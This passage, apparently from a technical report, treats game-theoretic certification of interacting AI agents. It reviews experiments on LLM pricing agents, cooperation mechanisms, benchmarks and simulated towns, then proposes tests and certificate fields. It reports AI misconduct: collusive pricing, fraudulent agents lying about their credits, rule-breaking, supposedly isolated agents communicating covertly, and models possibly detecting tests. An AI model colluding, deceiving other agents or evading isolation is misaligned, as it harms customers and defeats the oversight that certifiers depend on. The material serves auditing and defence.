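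Bichler and colleagues found high prices in a market where collusion should be harder, because the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. They first paired seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 possible ways. After ten million rounds, 25 of the pairs were near the competitive price. Language models kept prices high against copies of themselves when they set a new price every round after reading the full price history. When they instead received a summary every 25 rounds and replied with a probability for each possible price, prices moved towards the competitive level.

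An auditor who examines only the model and its prompt would miss this difference. The prompt does matter. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with two prompts, neither of which mentioned collusion. Prices rose above the competitive level with both, but rose further with the prompt that stressed long-run profit than with the one that said lower prices increase sales.

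The evidence is mixed on whether telling agents not to collude works. Keppo and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction, but *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a study in which a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, while an enforcement mechanism did. A certifier should therefore not rely on the prompt alone.

Hiding rivals' prices is not a dependable remedy either. When Keppo and colleagues hid them from one seller, the price increase fell from 22% to 7%. But Bichler and colleagues describe a pairing in which one agent could not see its rival's prices and both still charged well above cost. The agent with full information repeatedly set a high price, and the other learned to stay just below it.

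The certifier has to include the customers' interests in the required property, for example with the formula G (price ≤ 1.50). With this property, the answer to A-Nash is no if patient sellers can sustain both high and low prices, and the certifier then knows that the rules need to change. A stricter stability concept does not solve the problem, because the customers have no moves in the game and so cannot deviate.

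### Taxes, subsidies and payments between agents

*Equilibrium design* means changing a game so that its equilibria have the required property. *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Hyland, 2026) studies several ways to do this, including taxes, contracts and payments between agents. It also develops a logic-based method for constructing incentive schemes automatically.

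The two self-driving cars from the delegation game show how a tax works. Both take the motorway, with an average payoff of 3, although they would average 4 if one took the beachfront road. With a toll of t on the motorway, the payoffs become:

| | Car 2: motorway | Car 2: beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1: motorway** | 3 − t, 3 − t | 6 − t, 2 |
| **Car 1: beachfront** | 2, 6 − t | 0, 0 |

If t is between 1 and 6, each car prefers the road the other is not on. The only equilibria in deterministic strategies are then the two with one car on the motorway and the other on the beachfront. A subsidy of t for the beachfront has the same effect, but it costs the operator money.

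The toll creates a selection problem, because the cars now have to agree on who takes which road. If they can't, they may end up in a third equilibrium, where each chooses at random. With t = 2, each takes the motorway with probability 4/5, and their average payoff before tolls is 3.2 instead of 4. Charging only car 1 removes this problem, because car 2 then always prefers the motorway, so car 1 takes the beachfront and nobody pays the toll. To be fair to both, the operator can charge the cars on alternate days.

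A toll scheme is *static* if the charge never changes and *dynamic* if the charge can depend on what happened earlier or on the date, as when the toll alternates between the cars. Hyland analyses both. Dynamic schemes can do more, but the operator has to keep records.

A fine can also work where retaliation fails. As shown earlier, no finite period of retaliation deters the ticket reseller's agent if it values starving B at half of the service or more. If A and B play plain alternation and starving B is worth w per round to A, A must interfere in every second round to starve B, so any fine above 2w per interference makes starving B unprofitable. But if A puts its temporal-logic goal before any cost, no fine is large enough.

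The operator also has to know which agents to fine. Hyland examines contracts whose designer sees only part of what the agents do. With three or more agents sharing the service, for example, the operator would need the request log described earlier to identify which agents caused a collision.

Agents can also pay one another. Suppose A has priority access and can take every round. If a round is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, B can offer A 2 for every round that A leaves free. A then gets 2 instead of 1, and B gets 1 instead of nothing. If a round is worth the same to both, no payment makes both better off. Hyland studies a related problem in which agents can transfer some of their limited resources to influence each other.

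### Experiments with cooperation mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways to support cooperation: repeating the game with the same partner, showing agents their partners' past behaviour, letting them delegate their choice to a mediator, and letting them agree on contracts with payments. They used four games in which individual incentives lead to a bad outcome for everyone. In their version of the best known, the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

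The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each had instructions to maximise its own points. Every combination of models played every game three times under each mechanism, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a 1,000-step simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

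| Mechanism | How it could work in the prisoner's dilemma | Average payoff | After the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | Cooperate until the other defects, then always defect | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation: partner's past | Defect against known defectors | 0.32 | not measured |
| Reputation: also the past of partner's partners | The same, but excuse those who only punished defectors | 0.23 | not measured |
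| Mediator | Cooperates for both if both delegate, otherwise defects | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | A lone defector pays the other player 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The prisoner's dilemma shows an advantage of contracts over mediators. Once the contract in the table is in force, cooperation is a dominant strategy, because an agent gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. With the mediator, an agent that expects the other to delegate gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. But if it expects the other to defect, it gets 1 either way and has no reason to delegate.

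Tewolde and colleagues prove that with any of these mechanisms, agents can achieve the cooperative payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, the chance of another round has to be high enough, and reputation has to include the history of a partner's own partners. Universal defection remains an equilibrium, because agents can always refuse the contract or the mediator. The mechanisms therefore change the answer to E-Nash from no to yes, but the answer to A-Nash is still no. The experiment measures how often models select the cooperative equilibrium.

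Repetition scored much higher after the simulation than before it, which suggests that poor play by some models accounts for much of its lower initial score. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also often failed to delegate to a mediator when they should have. Reputation was disappointing, and extra information about partners' partners seemed to make cooperation slightly less likely, although the difference is small compared with the variation between games.

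A marketplace operator should treat these scores as a guide to which mechanisms to try, not as expected success rates. The games were short, all the payoffs were known, and the software enforced every contract. Each combination ran only three times, and developers have since released newer models. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that the same mechanisms could help agents collude. For instance, a contract that makes sellers compensate each other for price cuts would protect a cartel.

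### Repairing the shared service

The service's operator can solve A and B's problem without a contract, mediator or retaliation. When both agents request the service at once, the operator gives it to whichever got it less recently, instead of rejecting both requests. If neither has had it yet, A gets it.

| | B requests | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A requests** | the agent that got the service less recently gets it | A gets the service |
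| **A waits** | B gets the service | nobody gets the service |

The model now has to record which agent got the service last. It no longer has a clash state, and it needs five states: the initial state, one for each agent getting the service, and two for rounds in which both agents waited, distinguished by which agent got the service last.

Suppose A requests in every round. If B gets the service in some round, A is the agent that got it less recently, so A gets it in the next round. A therefore gets the service at least once in every two rounds, whatever B does. The same argument applies to B, so each agent can secure its goal alone.

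Both agents get the service infinitely often in every Nash equilibrium of the new game. If A did not reach its goal, it could do so by requesting in every round, so the profile would not be an equilibrium. The same holds for B. The answer to A-Nash is therefore yes. The claim is not vacuous, because it is an equilibrium for both agents to request in every round, so the answer to E-Nash is also yes.

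This argument works in any game where each agent can secure its own goal and the required property follows from all the goals together. It doesn't apply to M and D, because their goals conflict. It also doesn't guarantee low prices for customers of colluding sellers, because low prices are not among the sellers' goals.

The new rule also removes the selection problem. Requesting in every round is a dominant strategy, so A's developer doesn't need to know anything about B. Two developers who have never been in contact can both use this strategy, and their agents will take turns. The rule also protects against faults. If A malfunctions and requests constantly, B still gets the service at least every second round.

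If each agent instead wants the largest possible average share of the rounds, each gets exactly half in every equilibrium. This is because each can secure at least half by always requesting, and the two shares cannot add up to more than one.

The ticket reseller's agent can no longer starve B, because B can always secure its own goal. The reseller's agent wants to get the service while B goes without. It can therefore never reach its goal, so it has no reason to request the service. In one equilibrium, it waits forever and B gets the service in every round. The required property fails on that run, although the only agent that goes without the service is the one that stopped requesting it.

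The rule extends to n agents if the service always goes to the requesting agent that got it least recently. An agent that requests in every round gets the service at least once in every n rounds, because each of the others can go ahead of it at most once before its turn. But a developer can gain a larger share by registering more agents. If A's developer registers nine and B's registers one, B may get only one round in ten. To prevent this, the operator has to count all agents of one developer or user as a single caller, which requires reliably identifying who is behind each request.

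## Testing whether the agents meet the assumptions

A proof about a game applies to real agents only if they resemble the players in it, and how closely they must do so depends on the claim. On the original service, A and B can play forgiving alternation, in which the turn passes only when its holder has got the service. On the repaired service, which favours whichever agent got it less recently, each agent requests in every round. The table lists six assumptions behind equilibrium claims and shows what can go wrong in each arrangement when one of them is false.

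| Assumption | Taking turns on the original service | Always requesting on the repaired service |
|---|---|---|
| Goals are known and stable | A may block B for ever if it secretly wants B to fail | An agent that no longer wants the service stops requesting it, so the required property fails |
| Agents find and play good responses | A may keep colliding with B because it hasn't worked out that waiting would serve it better | An agent may wait for ever although a request would succeed |
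| Agents expect the same equilibrium | Both may think that it is their turn and collide in every round | No effect, because requesting is best whatever the other does |
| Agents observe what the model says they observe | An agent that doesn't learn when the other got the service can't tell when its own turn begins | No effect on the agents, but the service must record correctly who got it last |
| The set of agents is fixed | A third agent has no place in the rotation and may collide with both | A stream of new accounts can starve B |
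| There are no unmodelled channels or actions | Priority access lets A take every round | Priority access lets A take every round |

The repaired service has fewer assumptions to test, because neither agent has to predict or observe the other. But it guarantees one success in every n rounds only while n is fixed. An account that has never had the service always goes first, so a developer who registers a new account in every round can keep B waiting forever.

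### Goals that vary with wording and company

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 15 language models choose in 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, such as a negotiation over autonomous weapons. Each scenario is a realistic story structured as a simple two-player game. A model answers once for each side, so it plays against itself. The last column of the table shows how often the two answers together gave the highest total payoff, averaged over the models.

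| Game | Typical situation | Equilibria without randomising | Highest total reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | capability race | both defect | 47% |
| Chicken | brinkmanship | one gives way, the other does not | 77% |
| Battle of the sexes | agreeing on a standard when each side prefers a different one | both choose the same option | 47% |
| Stag hunt | adopting a safe practice that pays off only if both adopt it | both choose the same option | 57% |
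| Coordination | agreeing on a standard when neither side minds which | both choose the same option | 80% |
| No conflict | interests coincide | both choose the option that suits everyone | 100% |

The overall score was 61%, but a low score does not always mean irrational play. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that pursued only their own payoffs would both defect and score 0%. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 2%, Gemini 3 Pro 9%, GPT-5.2 59% and Claude Opus 4.5 98%. A modeller who predicted mutual defection from the payoffs in these stories would be wrong about Claude Opus 4.5 in at least 98% of cases. The most likely explanation is that this model gives weight to the other side's welfare, so its real goal differs from the one in the game.

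Wording also affects which goal a model pursues. When Cobben and colleagues added payoffs to the stories, equilibrium play in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken rose by 7.7 percentage points, while the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff fell by 10.6 points. When they showed the payoffs without the stories, the models chose the equilibrium in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. A certifier who measures an agent's goals with abstract payoff tables may therefore learn little about what the agent will do when it faces the same choice in an email from a supplier.

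The benchmark has limits. GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios and screened them for quality, although two people who sorted 30 of them by type of game agreed on 26. The choices were hypothetical, and each game lasted a single round. But the answers were fairly consistent. When 13 of the models faced a sample of 278 scenarios five times, 92% of their answers matched the majority choice. Cobben and colleagues had another model search the written reasoning for signs that the models had detected a test. It found such signs in 0.34% of cases, but a model could detect a test without writing this down.

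An agent's behavior may also depend on which other agents it interacts with. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents and the same rules against theft, violence and arson. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four. The table shows the percentage of actions that broke these rules.

| Model | In a town of its own | In the mixed town |
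|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it. The largest change in their data is the fall in Grok's violation rate in the mixed town, but the all-Grok town died out within four days, so its rate covers a much shorter period. Claude's rise rests on three violations in 8,168 actions. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town had rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%, which differ far more than Gemini's averages in the two towns. The published figures come from one run per town, though repeated runs showed the same broad patterns. These results are enough to reject the idea that testing a model among copies of itself settles how it behaves among other models, but not enough to predict whether it will behave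 better or worse.

An agent's behaviour can also change while its goals stay the same. For example, its strategy may be to steal only when its neighbours do, and equilibrium analysis allows for this. To test whether the agent's goals have changed, a certifier can offer it choices that affect nobody else, before and after it spends a long time with other agents. If it ranks the outcomes differently the second time, its goals have probably changed.

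### Finding good responses

An agent responds well if it can gain little or nothing by deviating. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) calls the most an agent could gain this way its *deviation gain*. The exploitability of a profile is therefore the largest deviation gain of any agent.

An auction experiment shows why the outcome alone may not reveal whether an agent responds well. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) studied negotiation over Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents delegate tasks to one another and bargain, and the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools. Neither protocol guarantees that a negotiation is efficient or hard to manipulate. In the auction, three agents submitted sealed bids for one item, and the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid. Under this rule, bidding exactly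 what the item is worth to you is a dominant strategy.

The agent that valued the item most, at 90, won all 30 auctions with each of two models. With Llama 4 Scout, it bid exactly 90 every time. With Llama 3.1 8B, it bid between 75 and 100 and bid its true value only once. If the rivals bid their own values of 40 and 65, as in the study's example, these errors cost the agent nothing, because any bid above 65 wins at a price of 65. But if a rival bid 80, a bid of 75 would lose an item that the agent could have bought for 10 less than its value. If a rival bid 95, a bid of 100 would win the item at a loss of 5.

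The smaller model's bids could therefore be part of a Nash equilibrium, but they were not a dominant strategy. A certifier who looked only at the winners would have missed the difference. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that a company could replace the model behind an agent and silently change the incentives in every negotiation the agent joins. Their evidence comes from two small models in the same family, and they had to correct a program that misread some bids.

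They also had pairs of agents divide two goods that the agents valued differently. An even split gives 75% of the best possible total, which the agents could reach by each taking the good it valued more. Pairs that reached a deal averaged between 75% and 84% of that total. Both agents could often have gained from further trade, so agreement alone is weak evidence that the agents played well.

### A theorem about agents that learn

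Agents do not need to play well from the start if they learn to. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that certain agents come close to a Nash equilibrium without special training if they play the same game forever.

These agents use a procedure called *posterior-sampling best response*. Each agent keeps a finite list of strategies that the others might be using, with a probability for each. After every round, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the strategies that best predicted what happened. It then draws one strategy from the list according to these probabilities and plays a best response to it. Kang argues that this suits language models better than the usual assumption of perfect optimisation, because language models generate answers by random sampling.

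Acting on a single guess has a cost, but Kang shows that it is limited. If p(g) is the probability the agent gives to strategy g, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss relative to the best response to all its beliefs is at most

D = 1 − Σ p(g)²,

which is the probability that two independent draws from the list differ. Suppose A thinks that B takes turns with probability 0.9 and always requests with probability 0.1. A then loses at most 0.18. Once A is 99% sure that B takes turns, it loses at most about 0.02.

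The convergence result for this procedure needs several premises:

- The same agents play the same game for ever, each with a finite set of actions, and a payoff one round later counts for a fixed fraction of a payoff now.
- Every agent knows its own payoffs and sees everyone's actions after each round.
- Each agent's list contains the strategy that the others really use. Economists call the general form of this condition a *grain of truth*, meaning that an agent never rules out something that can in fact happen.
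- As play goes on, each agent becomes certain of the true strategy, or of others on the list that would give it the same payoffs from then on.
- Each agent carries out the plan it has chosen.
- The game is outside a class called MM*, in which every player would get less by announcing one action in advance than by responding as well as possible to the most damaging mix of actions the others could use.

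The price game between agents M and D, in which one wants equal prices and the other wants different ones, is in the excluded class. An agent that announces its price gets 0 if the other responds in its own interest, but can get 1/2 by choosing its price at random. The game between A and B is not in the class.

Under these premises, for every ε > 0 there is, with probability 1, a round after which the agents' future play is always within ε of the play of some ε-Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. If μ and ν are the probability distributions over future play, the distance between them is

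d(μ, ν) = Σₜ 2⁻ᵗ · sup |μ(E) − ν(E)|,

where t runs over 1, 2, 3 and so on, and E over all events in the next t rounds. Kang also proves a version for agents that learn their own payoffs from noisy private observations.

This theorem is less useful for certification than it sounds. Kang gives no limit on how long convergence takes, so the agents might not converge until after the certificate expires. The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium they approach, and it could be one where A and B are permanently deadlocked. It covers only the situations that actually arise, so it doesn't show how an agent would respond to a deviation nobody has tried.

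The distance also gives most weight to the next few rounds. Two ways of playing that agree for ten rounds and differ completely afterwards are at most 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, apart. A small distance therefore doesn't show that both agents get the service infinitely often. The theorem doesn't directly cover the goal G F servedA, because no finite number of rounds affects whether that goal is met, while discounted payoffs depend mostly on the early rounds.

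The premise about lists is the hardest to meet. B's strategy includes how B learns about A, so A's list has to include an agent that learns about agents like A. Kang points out that such an agent still has a single fixed strategy if its way of learning never changes, and reports that the short lists in the experiments meet the premise. A certifier has no such list for another company's commercial agent, and an update to the agent's model would change its strategy partway through.

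Kang tested the idea with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight model, in five repeated games that included the prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes. Each game ran 20 times for at least 200 rounds, and the scores cover rounds 190 to 200. In the first test, any action that belonged to a one-round equilibrium or to a chosen cooperative pattern counted as a success, while in the other two, only the cooperative pattern counted. The table shows the range of scores across the five games.

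| How the agent chose | Any equilibrium action | Cooperative pattern | Cooperative pattern, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, reasoning switched off | 0–100% | 0% | 0–10% |
| Predict the other's next action, then act | 100% | 0% | 0–15% |
| Posterior-sampling best response | 100% | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

The first test was easy because both mutual cooperation and mutual defection counted as successes in the prisoner's dilemma, so two agents choosing at random would have scored 50%. In the tests of the cooperative pattern, the prompt described the pattern and instructed each agent to expect the other to follow it. Under the most successful procedure, the model only predicted the other agent's strategy, and a program then simulated possible responses and picked the best. The results show that the model and program together can carry out a given plan, but not how the model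 plays when it reasons freely, since Kang switched its reasoning off for the direct answers.

Kang also proves that agents that only predict the next action and respond to it eventually play an equilibrium of the single round. For A and B, every combination of actions in one round is such an equilibrium except both waiting, so this result would rule out only that combination.

### Expecting the same equilibrium

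Two agents can each respond perfectly to what they expect and still fail because their expectations conflict. Cobben and colleagues found a case of this in the game of chicken, where the worst outcome is a crash if neither side gives way. They added text to the scenarios describing a contract between the players or an exchange of messages. Models that were told the other side would give way often went straight ahead, which is the best response to that belief. Crashes rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages.

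In the battle of the sexes, the models matched in only 47% of cases, slightly less than the 50% expected if both chose at random. Claude Opus 4.5 matched in 68% and GPT-5 Nano in 23%. The models' 80% success rate in simple coordination games partly reflects a tendency to choose whichever option comes first. In a version with explicit payoffs, success fell by 10.5 percentage points from 85% when the options were in random order. Agents from different companies may well see the same options in different orders.

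All these scores come from models that played against themselves. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the average score fell by 6 points, and the most cooperative models took most of the loss. The most effective remedy they tried was a trusted mediator that recommended an action to each side, which raised scores by 31 points across six models. A certifier should therefore look for something outside the agents that coordinates them, such as a scheduler or a published rule, before relying on the agents to make matching guesses.

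### Observations, members and hidden channels

Agents often learn about one another through messages, which can be false. In the all-Claude town in Emergence World, agents committed no theft, violence or arson, but Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases of fraud. Typically, an agent told others that it had no credits left and asked for some, while the town's ledger showed that it had credits to spend. A model of the town that assumed agents observe one another's wealth would be wrong, even though the agents obeyed the rules against crime.

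The ledger also showed errors in the monitoring. A language model had flagged 28 possible deceptions in the mixed town, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only 12. Some of the false alarms were truthful reports of another agent's crime. A certifier should compare what agents believe with the service's records, not with another model's classification of their messages.

The set of agents changed within days. All ten agents died in both the Grok town and the GPT-5-mini town, and seven of ten died in the mixed town. The survivors there voted to create a new member, but it never appeared. In real deployments, the set of agents changes for other reasons. Users cancel subscriptions, developers open new accounts, and a model update can replace a player without changing its name.

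The available actions changed too. Agents in the simulation could write new tools and put them to a vote, and two of these tools came into use. A modeller also cannot leave out an action merely because a prompt forbids it. The agents saw the rules in a constitution, in their instructions and in the tool descriptions, yet more than one in twenty actions in the Gemini town broke them. Akkil and colleagues recommend that software block forbidden actions whatever the agent decides, and a modeller can safely omit an action only if it is blocked in this way.

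Albayaydh and Zhao built a similar control for messages. Their program checks the messages between two agents and rejects any that break the rules of the negotiation, such as one that reveals a sealed bid to a rival. It can control what agents learn through the protocol, but not what they learn from a note in a shared document.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and acted together. A certifier should therefore test whether the agents are isolated. Agents that can communicate may also deviate together, which a claim based on Nash equilibrium doesn't cover.

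### What older models reveal about newer ones

Most of the models in these experiments already have successors. The newest models Cobben and colleagues tested are from the GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 generations, and the auction experiment used much weaker ones. How long a result stays useful depends on what caused it.

Mistakes in calculation are likely to disappear as models improve. Llama 4 Scout made none of the bidding errors that the older Llama 3.1 8B made, and a leading model of late 2026 is unlikely to make them. Reliance on the order of options also seems to fade. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 3 to 6 points when the order was random, compared with 10.5 on average.

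An agent's goals depend more on its training than on its capability. Cobben and colleagues found no clear link between capability and total payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o reached mutual cooperation in 79% of cases and the newer GPT-5.2 in 59%, which is closer to equilibrium play. But Claude Opus 4.5 reached it in 98% of cases and the less capable Sonnet 4.5 in 75%, so the stronger Claude model was further from equilibrium. The next GPT or Claude model could move in either direction, so a certifier has to measure again for each new version.

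Agents can still fail to coordinate however capable they become, because without a convention to follow, A and B cannot work out who goes first even if they reason perfectly.

Greater capability makes it safer to assume that agents respond well, but it makes the model's omissions more dangerous. Suppose A has priority access but the model leaves this out. If A is a weak agent, it might never find the feature in the documentation and might take turns with B for a million rounds. The log would look like strong evidence of stability. After an upgrade, A reads the documentation and uses the feature to take every round, even though its incentives haven't changed.

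The certifier should therefore test the two assumptions on different agents. To check that agents respond well, it should test the weakest agent in the deployment, which is the most likely to make mistakes. To search for missing actions, it should use the strongest model available, even if the system doesn't use that model yet.

### Tests and reasons to stop

The table gives one test for each assumption. The certifier should fix every threshold before seeing the results, and run the tests with the agents' real tools, prompts and model versions.

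| Assumption | Test | Stop certification if |
|---|---|---|
| Goals are known and stable | Offer the same choice in different wordings, among different companies' agents, and before and after a long run | The agent ranks the outcomes differently, or gives up its supposed goal to help or harm another agent |
| Agents find and play good responses | Fix the others' strategies, compute the best possible payoff and compare it with what the agent gets | The deviation gain may exceed the ε in the claim |
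| Agents expect the same equilibrium | Start the agents many times with no shared history, in every pairing of companies | They fail to settle on the certified pattern more often than the claim allows |
| Agents observe what the model says they observe | Change a fact that the agent should not see, then cause an event that it should see | The hidden fact affects its actions, or it fails to respond to the visible event |
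| The set of agents is fixed | Try to open a second account, replace a model and remove an agent | The system accepts the change without alerting the certifier |
| There are no unmodelled channels or actions | Reward a strong agent for beating the highest payoff in the model, and reward separate agents for sharing a secret | They succeed even once in a way that the certifier can repeat |

For the test of good responses, suppose A's goal is the largest possible share of the original service and there are no timeouts. The certifier replaces B with a program that plays forgiving alternation and lets A start. A can then get the service at most 50 times in 100 rounds. If it averages 46, its deviation gain is 0.50 − 0.46 = 0.04. Since A's share is between 0 and 1/2, about 4,600 runs will measure it to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. The gain could therefore be as high as 0.05, so A would just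 pass if the claim allows ε = 0.05. The certifier then repeats the test for B.

To test whether A and B share expectations, the certifier can start them afresh 299 times. If they take turns every time, the certifier can be 95% confident that they fail to do so in less than 1% of starts. Five companies make 15 possible pairings, including those of an agent with a copy of itself, so the full test needs 4,485 starts. A marketplace that cannot run that many can use the repaired service, where the agents don't need shared expectations.

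A hidden channel is harder to find because the certifier doesn't know where to look. The certifier can flip a coin, tell only A the result, and reward both agents if B names it correctly. If the agents are isolated, B will be right in about half of all runs, and the chance of it scoring above 54% over 1,000 runs is less than 1%. A higher score means that information is getting through, and certification should stop until someone finds out how. A score near 50% is weaker evidence of isolation, because a later model may find a channel that these agents missed.

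## Writing the certificate and keeping it current

A certificate has to be precise enough for the people who rely on it to know which stable outcome it covers and when it stops applying. "A and B are stable" is too vague to be useful, because on the original service these two agents are stable when they take turns, when one starves the other, and when neither ever gets an answer.

### What a certificate has to state

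The table shows a completed certificate for the original service and another for the repaired service, which favours whichever agent was served less recently. The test results and the 90-day limit are invented for illustration.

| Field | Original service | Repaired service |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and versions | A and B, each with a hash of its model, prompt and tools | the same |
| Model | 2 actions, 4 states; simultaneous requests fail | 2 actions, 5 states; one of two simultaneous requests succeeds |
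| Goals and their source | G F servedA and G F servedB, from the users' instructions | the same |
| Required property | G F servedA ∧ G F servedB | the same |
| Stability concept | secure equilibrium, for one profile: forgiving alternation, A first | Nash equilibrium |
| E-Nash or A-Nash | E-Nash yes, A-Nash no | both yes |
| Coalitions and faults | no coalition gains; no faulty agent tolerated | no coalition gains; one faulty agent tolerated if the other always requests |
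| Method and error | proof for the profile; the agents took turns in all 299 fresh starts, so they fail to in under 1% of starts (95% confidence) | proof for every equilibrium; both agents always requested in 299 test runs, so they do otherwise in under 1% of runs (95% confidence) |
| Main assumptions | both expect A to start and see who gets the service; no third agent; no priority access | the service records correctly who got it last; fixed set of accounts; no priority access |
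| Expiry | after 90 days, or when either agent, the service or the set of callers changes | after 90 days, or when the service or the set of accounts changes; an updated agent needs a new test |

On the original service, each agent's success depends on the other's program, so updating A also ends the assurance B's user had. On the repaired service, B's guarantee does not depend on A's program. The operator controls the rule behind that guarantee and can vouch for most of the claim without seeing either agent's code.

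Other proposed certificates describe one agent at a time. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) suggests a signed record with the agent's identifier, capability tier, benchmark scores, auditor, date and expiry conditions. It also calls for a procedure to issue, renew, suspend and revoke these records, but leaves the details to future work. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a "Trust Certificate" but leaves open what happens when several certified agents work together. The running example shows the difficulty, because two agents that request persistently would each pass a test alone but would block each other for ever on the original service.

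### When users gain by misleading their own agents

The goals in a certificate usually come from users, who may have reasons to misreport them. Suppose A's developer limits A to one request every ten rounds unless the user marks a booking as urgent. Users who aren't in a hurry can then get faster service by marking their bookings as urgent. If they all do this, the certificate will list urgent goals that they don't have.

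Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, works out when honesty is a user's best policy. Each user gives a report to an agent, which turns it into an action in a shared mechanism such as an auction. Let π(t) be the agent's action after report t, and let Reach be the set of actions that some report would produce. U(m | θ) is the user's average payoff from action m if her true wishes are θ and the other users are honest. The most she can gain by misreporting is then

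W(θ) = max U(m | θ) − U(π(θ) | θ), with the maximum over all m in Reach.

Dube calls W the *within-range regret*. It is zero exactly when the agent responds to an honest report with the best action that any report could have produced. If W is at most ε for every user, honest reporting is an ε-Nash equilibrium among the users, where a deviation is a user's false description of what they want.

The paper's main example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The agent has one rival, whose bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 300. If the item is worth 200 to the user, the agent's best bid is 100, which wins a third of the time and earns a profit of 100 when it wins. The table shows what happens when the agent would bid half the reported value but a safety rule lowers that bid.

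| Safety rule | Bid and average profit after an honest report | Best possible for the user | Gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 33.3 | the same | 0 |
| Cut the part of a bid above 40 by 60% | 64, 29.0 | report 375: bid 99, profit 33.3 | 4.3 |
| Allow no bid above 40 | 40, 21.3 | the same | 0 |

Dube proves that the conflict is general when there is a single best action. If a safety rule makes the agent's honest action worse than the best one, either the agent gains by lying or the best action is unavailable. This also gives chatbot users a reason to reword a request that a filter has blocked, although wording that works may be hard to find.

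Under the 60% cut, lying was profitable with all 25 language models tested, which came from five providers. Seventeen of them bid exactly as the theory predicts. Because Dube imposed the cut from outside, the test provides little evidence about the models' own safety training. It does suggest that applying the restriction before the agent chooses could help. When five models picked from a list of permitted bids that included the best one, four chose it and had no regret, while the fifth, GPT-4o, bid too high.

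A bad agent can have a low W. For example, an agent that bids 0 whatever its user tells it has a W of zero, because no report would help. Dube says the most important open problem is certifying whose interests an agent serves.

### Sample sizes and a budget for drift

Dube's certificate contains the mechanism, a hash of the agents' versions, an upper bound on the gain from misreporting, a confidence level, and the number of samples.

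The bound is statistical because exact certification is intractable. Suppose one user gains by lying only when the other users' answers to yes-or-no questions make a certain logical formula true. To show that she never gains, a certifier has to show that no combination of answers makes the formula true, which is coNP-hard. Computing her average gain means counting the combinations that make it true, which is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP). With 30 other users and one question each, there are over a billion combinations. The calculation is easy if the certifier can list all possible reports in a table, but nobody can list every prompt a user might write.

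For an approximate certificate with error ε, the number of samples grows, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, as

H²(d + ln(n/δ)) / ε².

H is the largest possible payoff, n the number of users and 1 − δ the confidence level. Going from 10 users to 1,000 adds only 4.6 to the bracket. The number d measures how complicated the gain from lying can be as a function of what everyone wants. The bound needs d because it has to cover every false report at once, unlike an estimate of how often a fixed profile succeeds. For bidding programs with one adjustable multiplier, d is a small constant. Dube gives no value for language models, so for them the formula shows how the sample size grows but not how large it has to be.

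As with other deviations, a search for profitable lies may miss the most profitable one, so Dube recommends search methods that, when wrong, overestimate the gain from lying.

An update to an agent can make the bound wrong. Let Δ be the largest change that an update makes to any agent's action after any report, and let L be the most that a payoff can change per unit of change in one agent's action. With n agents, the gain from lying then rises by at most 2LnΔ, so a certifier doesn't have to test every update. It can publish the last estimate plus a safety margin s, keep a running total of 2LnΔ over successive updates, and take new samples before the total exceeds s.

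Suppose there are two agents, L is 1, the margin is 0.04 and each update changes actions by at most 0.002. Each update uses up 0.008 of the margin, so five updates fit within it and the sixth requires a new estimate. A hundred updates need at most 21 certificates, including the first. If each update changed actions by only 0.0002, three certificates would be enough. Each of the 21 certificates needs a confidence level of about 99.8% for all of them to hold together with 95% confidence.

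The method suits bids and prices, which can change by small amounts, but A and B can only request or wait. If an update makes A wait after even one instruction that used to make it request, Δ is 1 and the formula allows the gain to rise by 4, although no payoff exceeds 1. In such cases, every change to an agent's behaviour requires a new certificate. Δ is also hard to measure for a language model, since the largest change may occur on a prompt that nobody has tried.

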